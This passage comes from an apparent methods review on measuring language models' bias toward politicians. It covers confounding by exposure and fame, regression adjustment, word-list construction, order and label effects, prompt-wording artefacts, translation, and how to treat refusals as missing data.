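The high correlations for the full sample owe a lot to its design. Dropping the middle 4,600 of every 5,000 entities left two groups that are easy to tell apart. A measure that put everyone in the right group but ordered them at random within it would still correlate with exposure at 0.75. When the sorting into groups is perfect, the full correlation is:

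0.75 + 0.25 × (average of the two correlations within the groups)

For people's page views, this gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.82, which matches the figure in the table. The narrow range of exposure within each group, by contrast, tends to weaken the correlations there. A sample that included the middle of the exposure range would probably give a correlation somewhere in between.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements align more closely with exposure than with page views. Their results don't establish this, because every correlation they report is with exposure. A correlation of 0.84 with exposure doesn't rule out a higher one, such as 0.90, with page views.

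The study also measured judgements of popularity rather than merit. A model that ranks Stalin above a well-loved village mayor is right about who is better known, but the ranking doesn't show which of them the model would rate as honest. The prompts don't define "popular", which for a politician can mean well known or well liked.

Page views, the usual substitute for exposure, can distinguish a president from a parish councillor, but they did not predict exposure at all among the 200 obscure people. This may be the most useful result for researchers who study closed models.

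### Higher scores or more extreme ones

If a model recognises Adams more readily than Brook, it might rate Adams higher for that reason alone. It might instead produce both more praise and more criticism of Adams, so that famous people get the highest and the lowest scores while obscure people stay near neutral. Averaging the scores of famous people would hide that pattern.

Language models seem to favor the more famous name when they answer factual questions. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was more famous. The order of the two names had a bigger effect than fame.

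Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, but part of their evidence comes from how the test was designed. They kept multiple-choice questions fixed and varied how famous the wrong answers were, as measured by page views. In their "popular trap", all three wrong answers are more famous than the right one, so every mistake is a choice of a more famous answer. This contributes to the correlation of −0.86 they found between correctness and the fame of the chosen answer, across 22 open models on one set of questions.

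Accuracy is a fairer test. Llama 3 8B got 45.5% right in the trap and 44.9% when the right answer was the most famous option, so fame made no real difference. Some commercial models from 2025 did worse in the trap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 67.3% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. In another version, the right answer was "None of the above" and the wrong ones were one famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose the right answer 11% of the time and the famous name 34%, a modest advantage over the obscure names, which averaged 27.5% each.

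None of those questions is about who is better as a person or a leader. Goethals and Rhue (2024), in *One world, one opinion?*, came closer. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B, in ten languages, who was the greatest, most famous, most influential, most important or most impactful person in each of 15 roles. Changing the adjective changed the answers only slightly. Gandhi appeared in 70% of the answers about leaders, Nelson Mandela in 61% and Winston Churchill in 48%.

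Fame seems to explain only part of which leaders the models named as great. Adolf Hitler is one of the best-known leaders in history, but he isn't among the ten most frequent names. Fame may make a person more likely to be a candidate for the answer, while the model's evaluation of that person may still affect who gets named.

Tests of sentiment towards politicians are further evidence that fame doesn't simply raise scores. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, report average scores of +0.13 for John F. Kennedy and +0.12 for Jacinda Ardern, but −0.23 for Donald Trump, −0.34 for Joseph Stalin and −0.81 for Hitler. They chose politicians who are often in the news, so these scores can't show whether obscure politicians would score closer to neutral.

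Shwartz and colleagues' older experiment does include ordinary names for comparison. They had each model write 50 continuations of "Donald is a" and did the same with many other first names, then used a sentiment classifier to score how negative the texts were. For GPT-2 XL, the average score was 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Donald scored 0.55, Barack 0.51 and Hillary 0.49, so names associated with famous politicians from both parties drew more negative text than average. The most positive names differed little from one another. The researchers suggest that models usually write neutral text when they can't link a name to a particular person. Fame doesn't fully explain the results, because Alice had the most negative score, 0.62.

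A researcher could test both possibilities with two regressions on the same set of politicians:

score = a + b × log(exposure)

distance of score from neutral = c + d × log(exposure)

The coefficient b is positive if fame raises scores, and d is positive if fame makes them more extreme. Suppose two obscure politicians score 0.05 and −0.05, and two famous ones score 0.60 and −0.60. Then b is zero and d is positive, so a researcher who ran only the first regression would wrongly conclude that fame had no effect. None of these studies ran both regressions on politicians across the full range of exposure. Their results are more consistent with fame making scores more extreme than with fame raising them, but the evidence is limited.

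### Matching and regression

To adjust for exposure, a researcher needs to know what score the model typically gives someone with as much exposure as Adams. Matching answers this by finding such people. Suppose the researcher finds three politicians of similar rank with about as many mentions as Adams, and three with about as many as Brook:

| | Mentions | Scores of three matched politicians | Their average | Own score | Difference |
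|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1,000,000 | −0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Brook | 10,000 | −0.05, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The raw gap between Adams and Brook is 0.40. After matching it is 0.20, so differences in exposure could account for half of it.

Regression fits a line through the six matched politicians instead:

predicted score = −0.40 + 0.10 × log₁₀(mentions)

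The line predicts 0.20 for Adams and 0.00 for Brook, which gives the same adjusted gap. It also predicts 0.10 for a politician with 100,000 mentions, although nobody in the sample has that many. However, this method assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of exposure.

Both methods can mislead if researchers compare only averages. The standard deviation of scores is 0.40 among Adams's matches and 0.05 among Brook's. Adams is a quarter of a standard deviation above similar politicians, which is unremarkable, while Brook is two standard deviations below. If fame makes scores more extreme, a researcher should compare each person with the spread of scores at that level of exposure. Three matches are far too few to estimate that spread, and a real study would need dozens.

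People with equal exposure can still differ in other ways that affect the score. Lehmann and colleagues controlled for such differences by recording four yes-or-no facts about each question: whether the larger item was the more famous one, whether it came first, whether its name was closer to words such as "longest" in a set of word vectors, and whether the model's own estimates put the two items in the right order. They then sampled equal numbers of questions from all 16 combinations. Without this step, a model that picked the more famous item could have seemed to know which was larger, because larger things are often more famous. A study of politicians could balance party, office and name order in the same way, but it would soon have too few politicians to fill every combination.

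An easier control is to leave out obscure people. Buyl and colleagues required a minimum level of popularity on Wikipedia, but set it lower for rarer or more divisive occupations. The people who qualify still differ widely in fame, and the lower minimums could make a comparison between, say, activists and heads of government partly a comparison between less and more famous people.

For a forced pairing task, the regression has to predict a choice:

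log-odds that Adams gets a good word = order effect + b × log(Adams's exposure / Brook's exposure) + c × (difference in merit)

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, used an equation of this form for questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France has about three times as many mentions in their training text, but Brazil has about fifteen times the area, so choosing by mentions and choosing by area give different answers. They asked every question in both orders so that the order effect could capture any preference for the first or second name.

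For countries, the last term comes from an atlas. Nobody has an equivalent source for politicians' merit, and if the researcher leaves the term out, b can include part of the effect of merit. The same would happen if the term were left out for countries, since larger countries get more mentions (the correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62).

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how much an option's fame has raised its probability and divides that out. The correction similarly requires some questions with known answers to set its strength, but "Which of these two is more honest?" seldom has a known answer.

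### When coverage results from conduct

The main objection to adjusting for exposure is that politicians often get coverage because of what they did. In a collection of French news, *Combining Objective and Subjective Perspectives for Political News Understanding* (2024) found an average sentiment of −0.61 towards Penelope Fillon and −0.33 towards her husband François, a former prime minister. He had given her a no-show job for decades. The affair made her coverage hostile, and she would probably have had far less coverage without it, since she never held national office.

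Suppose a minister with no scandals has 50,000 mentions and an honesty score of 0.30, and each scandal adds 100,000 mentions and lowers the score by 0.20:

| Scandals | Mentions | Honesty score | Score predicted from mentions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 150,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 250,000 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

The regression fits perfectly, and after adjustment the minister with two scandals looks as honest as the one with none. The adjustment has removed a justified difference between their scores. It can remove deserved credit for achievements in the same way. If a sample contains equal numbers of politicians famous for scandals and for achievements, the two trends may cancel out, and the adjustment will do nothing. Its effect therefore depends on why the people in the sample became famous.

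Public figures can get coverage for reasons other than their conduct. In the same French study, Éric Zemmour and Valérie Pécresse had more mentions than Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who did better in the elections. A mayor may also get more coverage than equally good mayors elsewhere because the national newspapers have their offices in her city. Researchers are justified in adjusting for exposure when differences in it come mostly from such accidents and they want to know whether exposure alone shifts the score.

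When conduct also affects coverage, the researcher needs to include in the regression a separate measure of the evidence about each politician, as Chan and colleagues had for countries. The researcher could instead count only mentions from before the events in question, or only routine mentions such as lists of committee members. A scandal is less likely to affect these counts, though a politician's earlier conduct may still have influenced them.

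A study of what users read about Brook needs the unadjusted score, because users get unadjusted answers. The unadjusted score is also needed when the suspected bias works through coverage itself. If newspapers ignore the achievements of Brook's party, low exposure contributes to Brook's poor score, and adjusting for exposure would hide that unfairness. Publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted scores at least shows how much the adjustment changes the results.

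### Pretraining or later training

Adjusting for exposure makes most sense if the difference between Adams and Brook comes from the pretraining text. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) argue that one kind of bias arises after pretraining. They compared seven base models, which had only been pretrained, with the chat versions the same companies made from them. All had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked it to choose which country had acted more justifiably.

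The researchers swapped the countries' positions and also asked who had acted less justifiably. Their main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preferred answer usually flipped between the two questions, as it should if the preference is real. They measured preference in log-odds, where 0 means no preference.

The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 on favouring China, which wasn't significantly different from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. After the training that produced the chat versions, all three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. With only seven companies, six of the seven moving in the expected direction could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

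The comparison is weaker evidence about where the bias began than the title suggests. A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. The base version of Mistral put only 0.04% of its probability on the two answer letters, so its score means very little. The other base models put almost all their probability on those letters, but Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may still have preferences that this test doesn't bring out.

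The size of the Qwen result also depends on the answer format. When the chat model wrote a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country, and its score fell to +0.84. The study also tested countries rather than people.

Most of the evidence about pretraining concerns prominence. Chan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on ordinary text with some comparison questions added. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country had appeared more often in the text. Evening out the number of mentions per country weakened this tendency, which is direct evidence that exposure causes it. However, this required choosing different passages, so changes in topic may explain part of the result. The tendency faded as the models learned the right answers but never disappeared. If the same holds for people, frequency of mention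 should matter most for those about whom a model has learned little else.

Shwartz and colleagues found that the type of text mattered too. When a prompt resembled a news report and ended with the first name of someone often in the news, GPT-2 XL added the right surname for 62% of the people tested. An earlier model trained on fiction did so for 7%.

Later training doesn't seem to erase this ordering by fame. Both OLMo models in the exposure study had gone through later training, and their popularity judgements still tracked the pretraining counts. Abdallah and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with Zephyr 7B, a version further trained on preferences. Both scored −0.87 in the popular trap, but the trap's design pushes that figure towards −1 for any model.

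These findings are compatible. Pretraining may largely determine which people a model can describe and what information it can give about them, while later training changes the judgements it gives when asked. It is still unclear how much each stage contributes for politicians.

An open model family such as OLMo would allow a direct test, because its developers publish versions from different stages of training. A researcher could measure the probabilities of "honest" and "corrupt" after "Adams is" and "Brook is" at each stage. This works for base models because they only have to continue a sentence. If the gap between the two names first appeared after training on human feedback, the number of mentions in the pretraining text would not explain it by itself.

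## Adjective choice, question wording and refusals

"Honest" and "corrupt" are a well-balanced pair of trait words. Britz, Rader and colleagues had about 200 native English speakers in the United States rate each of 500 adjectives from −3 (extremely negative) to +3 (extremely positive) for *An English list of trait words* (2022). "Honest" averaged 2.58 and "corrupt" −2.67. Other apparent opposites are much less even. "Trustworthy" averaged 2.49, while "guarded", which might seem a reasonable opposite, averaged 0.02. A forced pairing task gives every word equal weight, so "guarded" would lower Brook's score as much as "corrupt" would.

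### How a word list can tilt the score

People tend to use positive words more often than negative ones, and this also holds for trait words. In the ratings that Britz and colleagues collected, the correlation between a word's favourability and the logarithm of its frequency was 0.21 or 0.23, depending on the frequency count. The correlation is weak, but a researcher who picks good and bad adjectives at random will usually get good ones that are slightly more common than the bad ones. Frequency can then affect the score in the ways described earlier.

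Some words have associations that their dictionary meanings don't reveal. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* gives the example of "cause", which people rate as neutral but often appears near words such as "damage" and "illness". "Restore" is also neutral by itself but appears near "health" and "peace". Other words have several senses. The same paper suggests that "dark" and "light" behaved differently from other words in its tests because they have common meanings unrelated to skin colour. Trait words such as "cold", "sharp" and "hard" have the same problem.

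The researcher may also put a word on the wrong list. In *BIPOLAR*, Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) had five models rate the sentiment of statements about Russia and Ukraine from 0 to 100. They had classed one set of statements about investigations as positive, but most of the models gave them negative scores. In a test on politicians, a similar mistake would count a bad rating as a good one.

Some negative words can describe misfortune as well as bad character. *Aligned but Blind* (2025), a study of racial bias, used 15 positive and 15 negative words, and the negative ones include "tragic", "sorrowful", "agony" and "suffering". This may matter little when the names stand for groups. But if Brook's child had died in an accident, a model could reasonably match Brook with all four words, and the test would count this as hostility.

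Descriptor lists for politicians often mix facts with evaluations. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), which tests models' partisan associations, lists 41 descriptors, including "multiple legal indictments", which a researcher can check, and "questionable morals", which is a judgement. The list also has "rampant corruption", "engagement in corruption and fraud", "involvement in political scandals" and "involvement in legal controversies". If a researcher added up the answers, a single court case could count against a politician five times. It would be better to mark the model's answers on factual items as right or wrong and use only the evaluative items for the association score.

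An adjective may also describe an office more than the person who holds it. "Powerful", for example, suits a president more than a mayor, whoever holds the two jobs. *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms* uses counts of how often adjectives come before "person", "woman" and "boy" in a large collection of books. To check whether a word suits one office more than another, a researcher could make the same counts for "president" and "mayor", then drop words that are much more common with one of them.

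The same check would help with gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* found that models used "beautiful" mostly for female politicians. The positive list in *Aligned but Blind* includes both "beautiful" and "gorgeous", so a woman could score well on it without being associated with competence. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2022), a study of 10 million comments, treats some seemingly positive language about female politicians as a form of sexism. A higher association score therefore doesn't always mean better treatment.

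### Pretesting and using several words per trait

Researchers can catch many of these problems by having people rate the words before testing any model. They can then match good and bad words on strength and frequency. The average rating alone isn't enough, because it can hide disagreement. In the ratings from Britz and colleagues, "controlled" averaged 0.08 but had a standard deviation of 1.49, while the standard deviation for "honest" was 0.67. Raters disagreed about whether being controlled is good or bad, so a model's use of the word is weak evidence of favourability.

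Britz and colleagues also asked how easily others can observe each trait, on a scale from 1 to 4. "Talkative" averaged 3.70 and "unfaithful" 1.98. Journalists can easily see whether a senator talks a lot, but text about a senator's fidelity is more likely to include rumour. Researchers could use such ratings to choose traits that a model is likely to have learned something reliable about.

Existing ratings are only a starting point, because the raters weren't thinking about politicians. In a British collection of 300 adjectives, *Positive and negative personality descriptors*, people rated the words as descriptions of themselves. "Stubborn" may mean something different in a friend than in a trade negotiator. In a pretest for Adams and Brook, raters should judge how good or bad each trait is in a politician.

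Pretesting doesn't guarantee a balanced list either. *The psychological mechanisms of the better-than-average effect*, a study of young Japanese adults, reduced 592 adjectives to 80 after two rounds of judgements. The positive moral words it kept were still more familiar than the negative ones, with average ratings of 5.4 and 4.7.

Using several words for each trait makes the result less dependent on any one word. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) uses eight categories, such as morality and knowledge, each with 15 positive and 15 negative words. The researchers ran the test 50 times for each category, with five positive and five negative words each time.

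Testing more words provides evidence that repeating the same few words cannot. Suppose a researcher runs eight positive words 50 times each. The model gives five of them to Adams every time and the other three to Brook every time, so Adams gets 250 of 400 answers, or 62.5%. The evidence is a five-to-three split among eight words, and eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 73% of the time. Treating the results as 400 independent answers would give a margin of error of about 5 points and make Adams seem clearly favoured.

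Item-level random effects deal with this by letting each word have its own tendency:

log-odds that a good word goes to Adams = general lean towards Adams + adjustment for that word

The analysis assumes that the adjustments follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates their spread from the data. If the words differ a lot, as they do here, the estimate of the general lean becomes much less certain. The method treats the words as separate samples, so five near-synonyms of "honest" would still make the evidence look stronger than it is. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) applied a similar method to older word-vector tests. With the short word lists common in that research, it usually found no strong reason to claim systematic bias, even where the standard single score suggested bias.

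### Name order and option labels

Models can favour an answer because of its position or its label. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 which of two sets of items, such as lists of five countries, was closer to a third set. They tested each of 180 groups of sets with 32 prompts, which covered every combination of five two-way choices: whether the labels were letters or symbols, which set got which label, which set came first, whether the question said "closer" or "farther", and whether the model had to explain its answer.

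Every set appeared equally often in each position, so a model unaffected by order would choose the first option half the time. GPT-4 chose it 63.2% of the time, and that rate depended on the rest of the prompt.

| Prompt feature | First option chosen |
|---|---|
| Letters as labels | 53.6% |
| Symbols as labels | 73.4% |
| "Which is closer?" | 70.4% |
| "Which is farther?" | 56.4% |
| No explanation | 67.9% |
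| With an explanation | 58.3% |

The letters themselves affected the answers, with GPT-4 choosing B over C 74.3% of the time. Replacing letters with symbols reduced the label effect but increased the order effect. When the options were in alphabetical order and the question asked which was closer, GPT-4 chose B in 91.7% of cases.

In a second experiment, Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 that they had randomised the order and labels, which made almost no difference. The same statement made Llama 3.1 more likely to choose the second option. Taking the majority answer across all 32 prompts did work. Each set then won about 50% of the time in both models, as it should have, because the researchers had drawn the sets at random.

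This control is called counterbalancing. For Adams and Brook, it means running every prompt with the names in both orders and averaging the results. If Adams gets "honest" in 80% of runs when listed first and 60% when listed second, the balanced figure is 70%. The researcher should also publish the two original figures, because a model that always chose the first name would have a balanced figure of 50%, the same as a model that had no preference and ignored the order.

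Order effects are often smaller in newer models, but they can be hard to predict. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) repeated questions 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. In 82.7% of the combinations of question and model, the answer never changed, and on average the models favoured the first option by only 2.1 percentage points. But in follow-up questions, 20 of 90 comparisons showed an order effect, mostly in GPT-5 mini. That model favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer freely, but the last option by 12.9 points in forced choices and 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions. Using the effect measured in one format to correct results from another could therefore increase the error.

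Researchers can control for labels by rotating the letters so that each politician is A as often as B. They can also have the model write the politician's name, though the frequency of the name may then affect the answer. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises research showing that the most probable first token often differs from the answer the model then writes. Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when researchers reordered the options. Researchers who measure only the probabilities of A and B should therefore check them against written answers.

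### Rating scales

A scale with many points may be less precise than it looks. The models that Filip and colleagues tested mostly gave scores in multiples of five, though the prompt didn't require it. If a model gives Adams 75 and Brook 70, that gap may be the smallest it would normally report.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, by Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), cites research on human respondents in which a neutral middle option had several possible meanings. A model's "neutral" rating of Brook's honesty may likewise reflect a balanced view of the evidence, a lack of information or avoidance of the question. Adding an explicit option not to answer separates avoidance from a balanced view.

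Rating scales also make it easy to give a socially desirable answer, as *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) points out. One remedy is to offer two equally desirable words and ask which fits better. "Honest" and "compassionate" have nearly the same average rating, so a model that had to choose between them for Adams couldn't just pick the nicer one. The choice would show which trait the model judges to fit Adams better, but not how favourably it rates Adams overall, because a model could choose "honest" over "compassionate" for someone it would rate poorly on both.

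*GYROval* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on how much the answer format matters. One study found that models' choices looked close to random after corrections for order and labels. Another found stronger cultural patterns when models could answer freely, and a third found fairly consistent answers across formats.

A researcher can check whether the answer format affects a result by running the same comparison in two formats. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 situations and choose one of three ways to handle each. It then repeated the test with ratings from 1 to 5. Every statistically significant link between personality and strategy kept the same direction. If Adams led Brook in a forced pairing task but not in separate ratings, the format would probably explain part of the lead.

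### Paraphrases and the prompt-artefact study

*The Unsampled Truth*, by Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), compares the effect of a test's wording on a model's answers with the effect of what the test is meant to measure. The study concerns personality questionnaires rather than public figures. Thirteen open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, answered as five invented people, one of them a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga. The questionnaire was supposed to pick up the real differences between these personas.

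The researchers then wrote or collected five versions of each of four parts of the prompt, which were meant to have the same meaning:

- the description of the persona
- the instruction, such as "Rate how much you agree"
- the questionnaire statement, such as "Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say"
- the answer symbols, such as 1–5, I–V or A–E

Crossing these with the five personas gave 3,125 prompts for each statement. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability of each of the five answers. They measured the difference between two prompts as the average number of scale steps the probability would have to move for the two distributions to match. The average difference between prompts with the same persona and statement ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the main questionnaire, depending on the model. That is large on a five-point scale, given that the changes to the prompt shouldn't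 affect the answer.

They also calculated how much of the variation in answers each component explained, and combined the results into an artefact share:

artefact share = variation explained by the four wording components / (variation explained by the four wording components + variation explained by the persona)

Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variation and the four wording components together explain 30%. The artefact share is then 30 / (30 + 20) = 60% of the explained variation. The other half of the total variation is unexplained, largely because of interactions between components.

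On the main questionnaire, which covers five broad personality traits, the persona generally explained more of the variation in answers in larger models. But even in the 14-billion-parameter models, the artefact share was above 50% for some statements. On a second questionnaire, about narcissism and other dark traits, the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% in most models. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols changed the answers more than paraphrasing the statement or the persona did.

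These figures probably can't be applied directly to politicians. A short description of someone's hobbies contains little information about narcissism, so the personas may have had little variation to explain, whereas models have often learned far more about a well-known politician. The artefact share also compares four wording components with a single real one, so adding wording components would tend to raise it. Not all the paraphrases were equivalent. One turned a habit of putting off "financial reviews" into "financial struggles", although changes to persona wording had relatively small effects. The researchers didn't test large commercial models.

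A researcher could easily adapt the design by replacing the five personas with five politicians and crossing them with five instructions, five paraphrases and five sets of symbols, for 625 prompts per trait. The choice of politicians would strongly affect the artefact share. Including a notorious dictator would increase the variation between people and make the share look reassuringly small, even if the test couldn't separate Adams from Brook. Counting how often Adams leads Brook across the 125 wordings would therefore help. It would be hard to blame wording for a lead in 120 of them, but not for a lead in 70.

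### Translation

Translating a prompt can change the question. Spanish has two verbs for "to be", and *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* notes that a template with "está" favours adjectives for temporary states. Its example, "Obama está bueno", sounds odd to Spanish speakers as a statement about his character. The researchers avoided this by having models supply words next to a name, with no surrounding sentence. They also reduced gendered adjectives such as the French "beau" and "belle" to one form, because grammar alone would otherwise have linked each form with men or women.

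In English, the words most associated with male politicians were more often negative than those most associated with female politicians, while the reverse was true in most of the other six languages. The researchers had to build their lists of positive and negative words from different sources for different languages, so some of this difference may come from the lists.

A balanced list of adjectives can become unbalanced when translated. Britz and colleagues started with 606 German adjectives and found that some of them had the same English translation. If three positive adjectives became one while all the negative ones stayed distinct, the test would change even though each translation was correct.

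One control is for a native speaker to translate the prompt and another to translate it back without seeing the original. New native speakers should then rate the translated trait words, since translation may have changed their strength or tone. A human test in the same language is also a useful comparison. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave models a word association test about Dutch street language and gave native Dutch speakers a matching reaction-time test. Native speakers' answers can also be unreliable, so it is risky to rely on one or two checkers. When the researchers asked participants twice whether they used the street language, 21 gave inconsistent answers.

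A translated prompt may also signal where the user lives. Filip and colleagues separated this effect from that of the wording by using prompts in Russian and Ukrainian as well as English prompts that suggested a Russian or Ukrainian citizen's perspective. Both kinds of change affected the scores. A researcher who compared only English and Russian prompts about Adams couldn't tell whether the wording or the user's apparent nationality had changed the scores.

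### Refusals as missing answers

All of these controls apply to the answers a model gives. If the model refuses more often for one politician than another, the comparison has missing data, and the result can depend on how the researcher handles the refusals.

*Refusal Is Not Scored*, by Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), shows how a standard method can hide the problem. The researchers asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example how the models would feel about renting a room to such a person. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of questions, about what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

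Many bias studies delete refusals before scoring, which removes this difference from the results. Including them can be more misleading, because a polite refusal contains no hostile words. When Kashif and colleagues used a model to judge each answer from the first set, it flagged bias 2.38 times as often in the answers about North Koreans, with refusals excluded. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, so the bias against North Koreans looked smaller even though the tested model refused to answer about them more often.

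One word list did appear to detect the refusals, but only because it included "can" as an offensive term and the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t". The first version of the filter used to find refusals missed 20 of them because they had a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. That error would have reduced the ratio of refusal rates in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from the bias in the answers it received. They also suggest a third category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. For Brook, this might include a reply that starts by declining to judge politicians and then lists Brook's scandals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also counted partial refusals separately, and found that refusal rates varied with gender, religion and sexual orientation.

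Suppose a researcher sends 100 queries about each politician:

| | Adams | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers | 60 | 40 |
| Unfavourable answers | 30 | 10 |
| Refusals | 10 | 50 |
| Favourable share of valid answers | 67% | 80% |
| Favourable share of all queries | 60% | 40% |

Brook leads among valid answers, but Adams leads if refusals count as unfavourable. Both calculations are needed, because the first describes only what the model writes when it answers, while the second describes how often a query produces a favourable answer, which may matter more to Brook's supporters.

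### Cohen and Kincaid's two-stage model

Wachter and colleagues used a two-stage model to analyse refusals and answers separately in a study of political ideology. One stage covered whether a language model avoided each of 105 statements, and the other covered the direction of its answers. The researchers concluded that the unmodified language models often avoided taking a position rather than showing a partisan one.

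In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) applied the idea to gender associations in three models from 2025. Each trial showed a word and two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". The model had to choose the pairing that contained the word's category, so a career word belonged with "Male + Career". In the incongruent half of the trials, the pairings went against the stereotype, pairing careers with "Female". Lower accuracy in these trials suggests that the stereotype interfered with the task.

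The test covered two topics, career and science, with 80 words each. Every word appeared in both a congruent and an incongruent trial, making 160 trials per topic and model and 960 in all. The two stages are both logistic regressions:

Pr(valid) ~ block × model × test type + (1 | item)

Pr(consistent | valid) ~ block × model × test type + (1 | item)

"Valid" means that the model chose A or B, and "consistent" means that it chose the pairing with the right category. "Block" is congruent or incongruent, and the multiplication signs let its effect differ between models and topics. The last term is the random adjustment for each word. The result of interest is the difference in accuracy:

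ΔP = P(consistent | congruent) − P(consistent | incongruent)

| Model | ΔP, career (95% interval) | ΔP, science (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

Claude was about 9 percentage points less accurate when the career pairings went against the stereotype, while GPT-5 showed no clear effect on either topic. As a check, Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the congruent and incongruent labels within each model and topic and refitted the second stage. Claude's career figure fell from 0.086 to about 0.004. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from chance or an odd selection of words, though the check can't show what in Claude's training produced it.

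Refusals had little influence on these results. Only 22 of the 960 responses were invalid, and 20 of those came from GPT-5, spread evenly over the conditions. GPT-5's rate of valid answers was at least 98% in the first-stage estimate, but 93.8% in the raw data. The estimate probably describes a typical word, while a few unusual words caused most of the invalid responses. The raw counts better measure how much data is missing.

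The model also has a limit that would matter for politicians. Its random adjustment lets some words be harder than others overall, but it assumes that the congruent and incongruent versions differ by the same amount, in log-odds, for every word. A test of Adams and Brook should also let the gap between them vary from word to word, since a scandal may affect "honest" much more than "hardworking". The two stages would then be:

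log-odds of a valid answer = a + b × (1 for Adams, 0 for Brook) + word adjustments

log-odds of a favourable answer, if valid = c + d × (1 for Adams, 0 for Brook) + word adjustments

In the example with 100 queries each, b would be positive because the model answers more often about Adams. If we ignore differences between words, d would be negative because Brook's valid answers are more favourable.

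### When the missing answers decide the order

The second stage describes only the answers that the model gave. Without assumptions about the rest, a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest possible results:

lowest = favourable answers / all queries

highest = (favourable answers + refusals) / all queries

Adams's range is 60% to 70% and Brook's is 40% to 90%. Brook could be 30 points behind Adams or 30 points ahead, so the data don't show which of them ranks higher. These ranges account only for the missing answers, and random variation between runs would widen them.

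The researcher can also calculate how many favourable answers Brook would need to match Adams. If Adams's ten missing answers were as favourable as the rest, Adams would have 66.7%, and Brook would need about 27 of the 50 missing answers to be favourable. Whether that is plausible depends on which questions the model refused.

Suppose half the questions asked about good traits and half about bad ones, and the model refused every question about Brook's bad traits. Brook's 80% then comes entirely from questions such as "Is Brook honest?" On the same 50 questions, Adams might have 45 favourable answers, or 90%. Adams's other 15 favourable answers would come from the 40 valid answers about bad traits. Adams would lead by 10 points on the questions the model answered for both, although Brook led by 13 points among all valid answers.

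Repeating a question until the model answers, as Filip and colleagues did after invalid outputs, would fill some of the gaps. But if the model refuses a question about Brook nine times and answers on the tenth, that answer isn't its typical response, so the researcher should record the nine refusals too.

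## Changing only the name in a fixed text

In the probes described so far, the researcher asks a model about a person, so the answer has to come from whatever the model has learned about that person. In a name swap, the researcher asks about a passage of text, records the answer, then changes only the name in the passage and asks again. Any change in the answer is a name effect.

When the text alone determines the answer, a name effect is a mistake, as in the earlier example of the auditors' report. A name effect is much weaker evidence of bias when the task is to judge sentiment, because the answer can depend on what the reader knows about the person. Most readers would call the sentence "X returned the donation the same day and told the ethics committee about it" favourable to X. But if X is Brook, someone who remembers that Brook has returned three such donations this year might read it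 as a complaint. The largest studies of politicians mostly use sentiment judgments.

### An early test on celebrities

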